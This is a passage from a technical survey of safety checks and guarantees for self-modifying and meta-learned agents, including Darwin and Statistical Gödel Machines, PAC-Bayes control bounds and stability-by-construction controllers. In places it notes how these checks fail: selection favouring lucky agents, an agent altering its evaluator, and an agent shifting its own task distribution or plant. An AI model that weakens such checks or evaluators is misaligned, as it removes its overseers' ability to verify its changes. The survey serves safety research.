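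*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* also tests SPIBB on a neural network trained to fly a simulated helicopter. This version replaces exact counts with a measure of how close the recorded states are to the current one, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Without SPIBB, the trained policy was worse than the baseline on average. With a threshold of 8 or more, it was better on average and in the worst tenth of 300 runs. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), reports improvements in safety and average performance at a threshold of 10.

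SPIBB is used to check a single update against a fixed dataset, not to monitor an agent that learns as it acts. It would be hard to apply to a recurrent agent such as RL², whose actions depend on everything that has happened in the task so far. Almost every situation would be new, so its count in the dataset would be close to zero and the new policy would mostly copy the baseline.

### A budget for exploration

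Conservative bandits learn while in use. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) adds a default action to the bandit problem and requires that, at every point, the agent's total reward be at least 1 − α times what the default would have earned. The further the total is above this limit, the more reward the agent can risk by trying other actions.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the usual procedure, in which a standard bandit algorithm proposes an action. The agent takes that action only if the budget would cover a pessimistic estimate of the result, and otherwise takes the default action.

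If the default always earns 0.5 and α is 0.1, the limit rises by 0.45 per round. Each default action therefore adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested action might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the agent has to take the default nine times before its first experiment. With α = 0.01, it has to wait 99 rounds. Once the agent has enough evidence that another action earns more than 0.45 on average, it can choose that action freely.

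In the setting of *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (2021), this caution reduces reward in only a finite number of rounds, so total regret grows at the same rate as without the constraint. Papers differ in which quantity they constrain. Some constrain the expected reward with high probability, while *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the reward actually received, for uses such as health care where losses below the baseline are unacceptable. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) lets the expected loss relative to the baseline grow logarithmically, and warns that a conservative wrapper's assumptions need checking before anyone relies on its guarantee.

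These proofs hold only if each choice leaves later rounds unaffected. In an environment with states, a bad action can lead to a state where even the baseline does poorly, as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* points out. The budget would then have to cover the later losses as well as the immediate one.

### A conventional learner inside a meta-learned one

*RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) combines the two kinds of learning differently, by running a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm alongside an RL² agent. RL² agents learn quickly on familiar tasks but fall behind on long ones, while conventional algorithms are slow but can converge to the best policy. For each new task, the conventional algorithm builds a model from the agent's experience and estimates each action's total future reward, or Q-value. The agent's network receives these Q-values and the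 number of times the agent has tried each action.

If the agent tries every action often enough in every state, the Q-values converge to the correct values, with an error roughly proportional to 1/√t after t steps. Choosing the action with the highest Q-value is then optimal, and the agent can ignore the rest of its history. But the agent isn't guaranteed to act this way, because meta-training determines how much the network relies on the Q-values.

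Bhatia and colleagues tested RL³ against an improved version of RL² that uses a transformer. On bandits with 500 pulls, they scored about the same (393 and 392). In random environments with 10 states, RL³ kept improving as the agent had more time to learn, while the RL² agent got worse. On a 13 × 13 grid with obstacles and dangerous squares, RL³ was clearly better, including on variations absent from its training. On this grid, it took about twice as much computation, but grouping neighboring squares for the conventional algorithm cut the extra computation to 10 percent and kept at least 90 percent of the performance.

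A designer could turn the conventional algorithm into a real fallback by switching to it permanently after a fixed number of steps. Its convergence proof would then apply from that point on, as it does for an optimizer that returns to a constant step size. The algorithm would still have to explore every state enough, which is unsafe if some mistakes are irreversible. The current version of RL³ also requires a small, fully observed environment.

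### Rewriting the learner after a proof

The strictest check on a change to the learner is a proof that the change is worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite all of its own code under this condition. It starts with an ordinary learning algorithm, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about the environment and the utility it should maximize. It carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

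utility of switching now > utility of continuing with the current code

Continuing with the current code includes searching for better rewrites, so a proof that switching to a rewrite is better than continuing also shows that it is better than waiting for any alternative the search might find later. This is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which assumes that the axioms are consistent. The theorem does not guarantee that the new code is the best possible program or even a good one. If the search finds no proof, the original learning algorithm keeps running as the fallback.

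The machine runs short programs that might produce a proof and gives each a share of the time equal to its initial probability. The smaller the right program's share, the longer the search takes compared with running that program directly. If the program consists of 20 instructions chosen from 10 equally likely ones, its share is 10⁻²⁰, so finding it could take about 10²⁰ times as many steps as running it directly.

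Schmidhuber also notes that some useful rewrites have no proof within the axioms, and others have proofs too long to find. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) describes the machine as still unimplemented and the required proofs as extremely hard, because they must cover all later rewrites. The axioms must also describe the environment correctly, just as a shield's abstraction must.

### Benchmarks instead of proofs

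*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with benchmark tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

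After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The archive can contain agents that are worse than their parents, because Zhang and colleagues want to keep ideas that might be useful later. The test therefore does not guarantee that each change is an improvement. The rules for selecting agents and maintaining the archive stay fixed.

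Repeated testing also favors lucky agents. Suppose 80 agents can each solve 20 percent of all tasks and take a test of 60 tasks. The best of them will probably score about 33 percent by chance. A rise to 50 percent would be too large for chance to explain, but an agent could easily accept many small changes that do nothing.

Other self-modifying systems differ in how much they can change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Harness* (2026) is more restrictive, with a fixed language model proposing limited edits to its harness, the surrounding code that manages its tools and context. An acceptance rule rejects any edit that lowers performance on either the tasks used to develop it or a separate set. The edits improved results for all nine combinations of model and benchmark,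 but the benchmarks stayed the same throughout.

### An error budget for a lifetime of changes

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance that a system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement. They allow a total error probability δ and divide it among all future tests, for example by giving test k the share

αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1))

The kth test compares a proposed new version with the current one on fresh data and wrongly accepts it with probability at most αₖ. The values αₖ add up to δ, so the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is at most δ, however many changes the system proposes and however it chooses them.

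One of their tests works like a series of bets. It starts with a capital of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of its capital on the new version in each comparison. If the fraction is one half, a win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ, so the system can check the capital after every comparison and accept the change once the capital reaches that level. For δ = 0.05, the first test requires a capital of 40, which takes 10 straight wins to reach, and the tenth requires 2,200, which takes 19.

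In one experiment, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. With only a quick test on eight comparisons, 76.5 percent of runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the shared error budget, no run did. Final accuracy rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but the number of comparisons per run rose from 320 to 2,848. An ordinary test with a 5 percent error rate each time did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons, so this experiment does not show an advantage for the shared budget.

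Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100. The system accepted a version trained further at a lower learning rate, which was 11.9 percentage points more accurate in a test with 25,000 comparisons. It then rejected a version that had gained 0.4 points in development but nothing in the new test. The experiment was a single run with two decisions. Wu and colleagues do not count earlier positive results on CIFAR-10 and LunarLander as certified improvements, because the reported bounds don't support them.

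Detecting small improvements takes a lot of data. By their formula for a simpler test, detecting a 1-point improvement with 90 percent probability takes about 236,000 comparisons on the first attempt and 368,000 on the tenth. A higher average score also doesn't rule out rare disasters. Unlike a Gödel machine, which could rewrite its own proof searcher, the system must not change its evaluator, its test data or the record of its error budget.

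*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a condition for accepting a change that might help some tasks and harm others. If a share w of the tasks gains L on average, and the scores on the rest change by D on average in either direction, the overall change in score is at least wL − (1 − w)D. With w = 10 percent and D = 3 points, the bound guarantees an overall improvement only if the first group gains more than 27 points on average.

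### Agents that keep changing after deployment

These tests assume that the evaluation does not depend on the agent. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that a self-modifying agent may produce its own training data, tests and tools. A proof that assumes a fixed source of data then no longer applies, though its conclusion may still hold. Sengupta cites a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues on repeated retraining when the data respond to the deployed model. For an L-smooth, μ-strongly convex loss, the process converges if the data shift by less than μ/L times the change in the model. With a condition number of 100, the shift must be less than 1 percent of that change. No such theorem covers Sengupta's complete system, and Sengupta leaves its convergence as an open conjecture.

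That system, SEA, keeps the language model fixed and changes only its instructions and harness. In single runs on 52 software problems, SEA's search and repair methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. But Sengupta left the statistical check on harness edits out of these runs because it took too long, so the results don't show that the check works on an agent in use.

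Most of the other checks also have little testing on agents that continue to change in use:

| Check | How the agent changed during the tests |
|---|---|
| Shield (Alshiekh and colleagues) | It learned throughout, in simulation |
| SPIBB (Laroche and colleagues) | One update from a fixed dataset |
| RL³ (Bhatia and colleagues) | Fixed weights, but the agent learned within each task |
| Benchmark tests (Zhang and colleagues) | It edited its code between tests |
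| Error budget (Wu and colleagues) | One accepted and one rejected update to an image classifier |

None of these experiments used a discovered update rule such as Disco103. However, agents that change during use already exist. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on software problems.

Restoring an earlier version is the obvious fallback for such agents. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that this reverses only the effects that the recovery system was designed to handle. The system can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't take back a payment or a message. The paper therefore recommends separate authorization and spending limits for actions with serious consequences, and warns that creating a new capability must not give the agent permission to use it.

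## Agents that are stable by construction or bounded by statistics

Besides run-time checks, two kinds of guarantee for learned optimizers apply to agents: limits built into the learned part, and statistical bounds computed from sample runs. Control engineers developed a version of the built-in limits in the 1970s.

### Every controller that keeps a linear system stable

A controller observes the state of a system, called the plant, and chooses an input to it. Take a plant with one state variable:

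xₜ = 2xₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Here u is the input the controller applies, w is an external disturbance, and w₀ is the starting state. Without control, the state doubles at every step. The controller uₜ = −kxₜ changes the factor from 2 to 2 − k, so the state shrinks only if k is between 1 and 3. If someone trained k by gradient descent, a single large step could move k outside this range and make the plant unstable.

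The Youla parametrization, named after the engineer Dante Youla, removes this danger. It starts from any controller that works, such as uₜ = −1.5xₜ, and adds a learned response to the disturbances:

uₜ = −1.5xₜ + m wₜ

The controller can calculate the disturbance as xₜ − 2xₜ₋₁ − uₜ₋₁, which is the part of the new state that the model of the plant does not explain. The state then follows

xₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ + m wₜ₋₁ + wₜ

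The factor 0.5 does not depend on m, so the effect of a disturbance dies out for every m. A disturbance of 1 is gone after one step when m = −0.5, but when m = 100 it raises the state to 100.5 before the state starts to halve.

In general, the learned part can respond to all past disturbances. It only has to be stable, which here means that disturbances with finite energy (a finite sum of squares) produce a response with finite energy. Every linear controller that stabilizes the plant can be written in this form. For example, uₜ = −2xₜ corresponds to m = −0.5. The controller uₜ = −5xₜ, which makes the plant unstable, would need a learned part that grows without limit.

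### Neural system level synthesis

Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Neural System Level Synthesis*, extend this idea to nonlinear plants. If F predicts the next state from past states and inputs, their controller is

u = K′(x) + M(w), with w = x − F(x, u)

where each letter stands for a whole sequence over time. K′ is a base controller that already stabilizes the plant, and M is the learned part. They prove that the controlled plant stays stable for every stable M. If K′ is itself a stable map from states to inputs, some stable M reproduces any stable behavior that a controller could achieve.

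If a target controller responds to the disturbances w with states x̂ and inputs û, then this M is given by M(w) = û − K′(x̂). From the same starting state, both controllers choose the same input, so they reach the same next state and again choose the same input. In the linear example, the target uₜ = −2xₜ gives x̂ = w and û = −2w, so M(w) = −2w + 1.5w = −0.5w.

Furieri and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network for M, a type of recurrent network that is stable by construction for any weights. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train it without constraints, and the controller remains stable even if training stops early. Such networks may represent far fewer responses than the theorem covers, so they may be unable to represent the best controller.

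The construction matches a proven optimizer with a decaying deviation term by term:

| | Controller | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Proven part | Stabilizing base controller | Gradient descent step |
| Learned part | Stable response to disturbances | Deviations with finite energy |
| Outside influence | Starting state and later disturbances | Starting point |
| Guaranteed to have finite energy | States and inputs | Gradients and updates |

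Martin and Furieri treat the iterate as the state of a plant, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, and the update rule as its controller. With gradient descent as the base controller, their learned optimizer is uₜ = −η∇f(xₜ) + vₜ. The starting point is the only disturbance, so their theorem can make the deviations vₜ depend on it alone. Martin and colleagues draw the same comparison between optimizers and controllers for deviations that shrink exponentially.

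Furieri and colleagues tested their method on simulated vehicles slowed by drag. The base controller pulled each vehicle toward its target with a force proportional to the distance. The training loss penalized distance from the target, control effort and collisions. In one task, two vehicles had to pass through a narrow valley, and in another, 12 had to trade places. Training runs lasted 100 steps, or five seconds. The trained controllers avoided collisions in both tasks.

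Furieri and colleagues then ran the valley task for 500 steps from 10 random starts, with both untrained and trained weights. The total loss leveled off in every run, so the vehicles settled at their targets. This is an experimental result. Because the drag is nonlinear, the theorem guarantees only that the signals stay bounded in this task. The theorem also doesn't rule out collisions, which were only penalized in the loss.

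### What a wrong model does to the guarantee

An optimizer's plant is an addition, which a computer carries out almost exactly, whereas a robot's plant is a physical machine. The robot's controller needs a model of that machine to calculate the disturbances. If the model is wrong, the calculated disturbance contains part of the state, and the learned response feeds that part back into the plant.

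Suppose the true factor in the linear example is 2.2 instead of 2. The base controller still works, since it multiplies the state by 0.7 at each step. But the calculated disturbance is now wₜ + 0.2xₜ₋₁, and without new disturbances the state follows

xₜ₊₁ = 0.7xₜ + 0.2m xₜ₋₁

The state shrinks to zero only if m is between −5 and 1.5. With m = 2, it eventually grows by about 7 percent per step. A 10 percent error in the model has limited a guarantee that held for every m to this range. A designer who knows the maximum error could keep the learned part within a safe range, but this would also exclude some useful responses.

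Even with a perfect model, stability is a modest requirement. A delivery robot that circles a parking lot forever has a bounded position and speed but never makes a delivery. Furieri and colleagues treat stability as a strict requirement and use training to reduce the loss as far as possible, so the loss still has to capture what the designer wants.

The learned network has a memory, so it could adapt during a run as an RL² agent does, by changing its activations while its weights stay fixed. The theorem covers this kind of learning, but it does not automatically cover weights that change while the plant is running, because switching repeatedly between stable networks can produce an unstable response.

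### Bounds on how often a policy fails

A designer without a reliable model of the environment can collect examples of environments instead. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) treat each environment as one sample, run the policy in it for a fixed time, and give the run a cost between 0 and 1. They then apply a PAC-Bayes bound, as others have done for learned optimizers, which gives an upper limit on the average cost in new environments from the same distribution. This requires no formula for the robot's motion or sensors, only the ability to simulate or carry out the runs.

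In one test, a simulated vehicle drove for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders and steered using 20 distance readings. Majumdar and colleagues supplied 50 steering rules, and training determined how often each was used. The table shows the upper limit on the collision rate that holds with 99 percent confidence, next to an estimate of the true rate from 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed limit | Estimated true rate |
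|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

A hundred environments are enough for a useful guarantee because the policy is simple. With 50 rules and a prior that weights them equally, the divergence is at most ln 50, or about 3.9. When Majumdar and colleagues trained 10 continuous parameters on 100 environments, the guaranteed success rate was 77.6 percent and the measured rate was 92.5 percent.

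They also trained a neural network to choose how a robot arm grasps an object. With 2,000 training objects, the bound guaranteed success on at least 70.6 percent of new objects, and the arm succeeded on 82 percent of 1,000 test objects. The same network trained without the bound succeeded on 78 percent, so the penalty for moving far from the prior seems to have reduced overfitting.

For a small drone, 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 percent, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. Twenty flights are too few to confirm the guarantee, because that result is compatible with true success rates from about 68 to 99 percent. The guarantee applies to simulated environments, so it covers real flights only as far as the simulation is accurate.

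None of these policies learned during use. But the theorem also covers policies that depend on the whole history of sensor readings, including an RL² agent with fixed weights. If each sample is a complete run on a new task, the cost can include everything that goes wrong while the agent is learning. The bound then limits the average cost of the agent's learning over a fixed period, and it requires no proof about how the agent learns.

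### Bounds at two levels of learning

In supervised meta-learning, the result is harder to measure. A learner may get only a few labeled examples per task, and it can do well on those but poorly on others from the same task. A bound must therefore cover both new examples of a known task and new tasks.

Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, add a separate term for each. In their method, the meta-learner learns a prior from the observed tasks, and the learner starts each new task from it. With n tasks, m examples per task and confidence 1 − δ, the terms are at least

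√(ln(2nm/δ)/(2(m − 1))) for new examples, and √(ln(2n/δ)/(2(n − 1))) for new tasks

With 100 tasks, 95 percent confidence and all divergences at zero, the term for new tasks is 0.20. The other term is 0.09 with 1,000 examples per task. With five examples per task it is 1.11, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Adding tasks slightly increases this term, since the number of tasks, n, appears in the logarithm. Training increases the divergences and therefore both terms.

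Farid and Majumdar (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, keep the PAC-Bayes term for new tasks but replace the term for new examples with one based on uniform stability. Uniform stability limits how much the loss can change when one training example is replaced, and is unrelated to the stability of a plant. A learner that takes only a few gradient steps cannot depend much on any single example, so its stability term is small.

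Their first test was to separate points inside a randomly placed circle from points outside it, with 10 training examples. At 99 percent confidence, the loss on new tasks was guaranteed to be at most 0.22, and the measured loss was 0.17. Amit and Meir's method gave a bound of 1.05, which rules nothing out. For matching sentences to one of four Wikipedia articles, with one example per article, the new bound was 0.50 and the measured loss was 0.39.

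The method failed to give a useful bound on Omniglot, a standard set of handwritten characters, partly because the larger network increased the divergence. A version with reweighted penalties still helped there, though it had no guarantee. In a test designed to expose networks that memorize labels, this version's accuracy was 87.9 percent after one example per character, compared with 23.4 percent for ordinary MAML.

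These experiments covered only supervised tasks, although Farid and Majumdar suggest extending the work to reinforcement learning. The term for new examples would need a different argument there, because an agent's actions determine its later observations, and changing one early observation can change everything that follows. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole run as one sample, so the proof does not have to compare individual observations.

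### What finite runs can show about an agent

Sucker and Ochs expect their method to apply to other sequential models, as long as the next state depends only on the current state, some fixed settings and fresh randomness. An agent that learns with a discovered rule such as Disco103 fits this description if the state includes the environment, the agent's parameters and the rule's memory. The fixed settings are then the rule's weights and the choice of task.

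The statistical part of their method can bound the probability of almost any property of a run. In practice, someone has to be able to check the property on sample runs of limited length:

| Property | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| No collision within 1,000 steps | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches the coin eventually | Yes | No |
| Never collides | No | Yes |
| Policy converges | No | No |
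| Long-run average reward is above a threshold | No | No |

"No collision within 1,000 steps" can be a much weaker claim than "never collides." An agent with a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 per step completes 99 percent of 1,000-step runs safely but is almost certain to collide within a million steps.

For optimizers, Sucker and Ochs close this gap with a theorem that derives convergence from conditions on individual steps. Agents would need their own theorem. Some cases are easy to prove, such as that a Simplex system stays safe indefinitely if a run ends in a recoverable state and the baseline controller takes over. Proving that the policy converges is harder, because the conditions for optimizers require the exact loss and gradient at every step, which a reinforcement learning agent can only estimate.

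The sample tasks also have to vary enough to expose a wrongly learned goal, like running to the end of the level in CoinRun.

### Average safety violations across tasks

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for agents that learn a series of tasks with safety constraints. Each task is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximizes reward while keeping its expected total cost, such as the number of falls, below a limit. Within a task, the agent uses CRPO, a hand-designed algorithm that changes the policy to increase reward when the constraints hold and to reduce the relevant cost when one is violated.

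After M steps of CRPO, the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are both at most

2D/(αM) + 4αSA/(1 − γ)³

where α is the step size, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, and costs are at most 1 per step. D measures how far the starting policy is from the best policy for the task. The meta-learner can reduce the bound by choosing a starting policy close to what new tasks require. After each task, it updates the starting policy and the step size.

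Averaged over T tasks, the bound becomes proportional to

(1/√M) √(1/√T + e + D̂²)

Here D̂² is the average divergence of the learned policies from the best shared starting policy, and e is the average error from using estimates, since the meta-learner has no access to the best policies. Adding tasks shrinks only the 1/√T term. Unless the tasks have nearly identical solutions, the agent still needs many steps in each one.

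The constants are large. In a grid with 16 squares, 4 moves and γ = 0.9, with D = 1 and the best step size, the single-task formula requires about 205 million steps to guarantee an excess cost below 0.1. A starting policy with D = 0.1 reduces this to about 20 million.

The guarantee also leaves several kinds of harm uncovered:

- It applies to the policy that CRPO returns after M steps, not to what the agent does while learning.
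- It limits an average. If the average excess over 100 tasks is 0.1, a single task could account for all of it with an excess of 10.
- The starting policy must give every action a positive probability in every state, including actions that cause irreversible harm.

In experiments, the learned starting policy did better than the theory guarantees. On Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice while avoiding holes, it reached higher rewards and lower constraint violations sooner than the alternatives. On Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm, its violations fell to zero. A policy trained on a different Acrobot task also achieved high rewards but did not satisfy both constraints. Khattar and colleagues leave methods with no violations to future work.

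### When the agent changes what it meets

An agent's actions always affect what it sees next. Within a run, this does not invalidate the bound of Majumdar and colleagues, because the cost comes from running the same policy in the sampled environment. The bound fails when the agent's behavior in one run affects which environment comes next.

Suppose a delivery robot fails on 2 percent of clear routes and 90 percent of blocked ones, and 5 percent of the sampled routes are blocked. Its failure rate in tests is 6.4 percent. In use, each failed delivery leaves a parcel that blocks the next route, and 5 percent of the other routes are still blocked. The long-run failure rate rises to 39 percent, even though the policy is the same. Drawing more samples from the original distribution would not reveal the problem.

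Majumdar and colleagues also derived a bound that allows for a limited shift, measured by the divergence between the new and old distributions. They tested it with larger obstacles and a permitted divergence of 0.08. With 5,000 environments, the bound guaranteed a success rate of 80.3 percent, compared with a measured rate of 91.8 percent. The delivery robot shifts its own distribution by about 0.61. If its designer had allowed for that much, the bound would have been valid but would have limited the failure rate only to about 46 percent.

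The two-level bounds for meta-learning and the method of Sucker and Ochs also rely on independent tasks, so they fail in the same way. If the agent changes its task during a run, the task can be treated as part of the state, but the sample runs must then include those changes.

Khattar and colleagues' bound is less sensitive because it comes from online learning, which does not assume that tasks are drawn from a fixed distribution. It holds for any sequence of tasks, even one influenced by the agent's earlier behavior. But its size depends on how similar the tasks are, so an agent that makes its later tasks more varied weakens its own guarantee. A second version compares the agent with a starting policy that changes over time, and this bound grows with the total distance that policy has to move.

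The stability theorem of Furieri and colleagues covers every sequence of disturbances of the permitted kind, so it doesn't depend on any distribution. The model F already includes the effects of the controller's actions on the state. An agent can still undermine the guarantee by changing the plant, for instance by wearing out its brakes or picking up a heavy load. The model is then wrong, and a learned response that was safe for the old plant may destabilize the new one.
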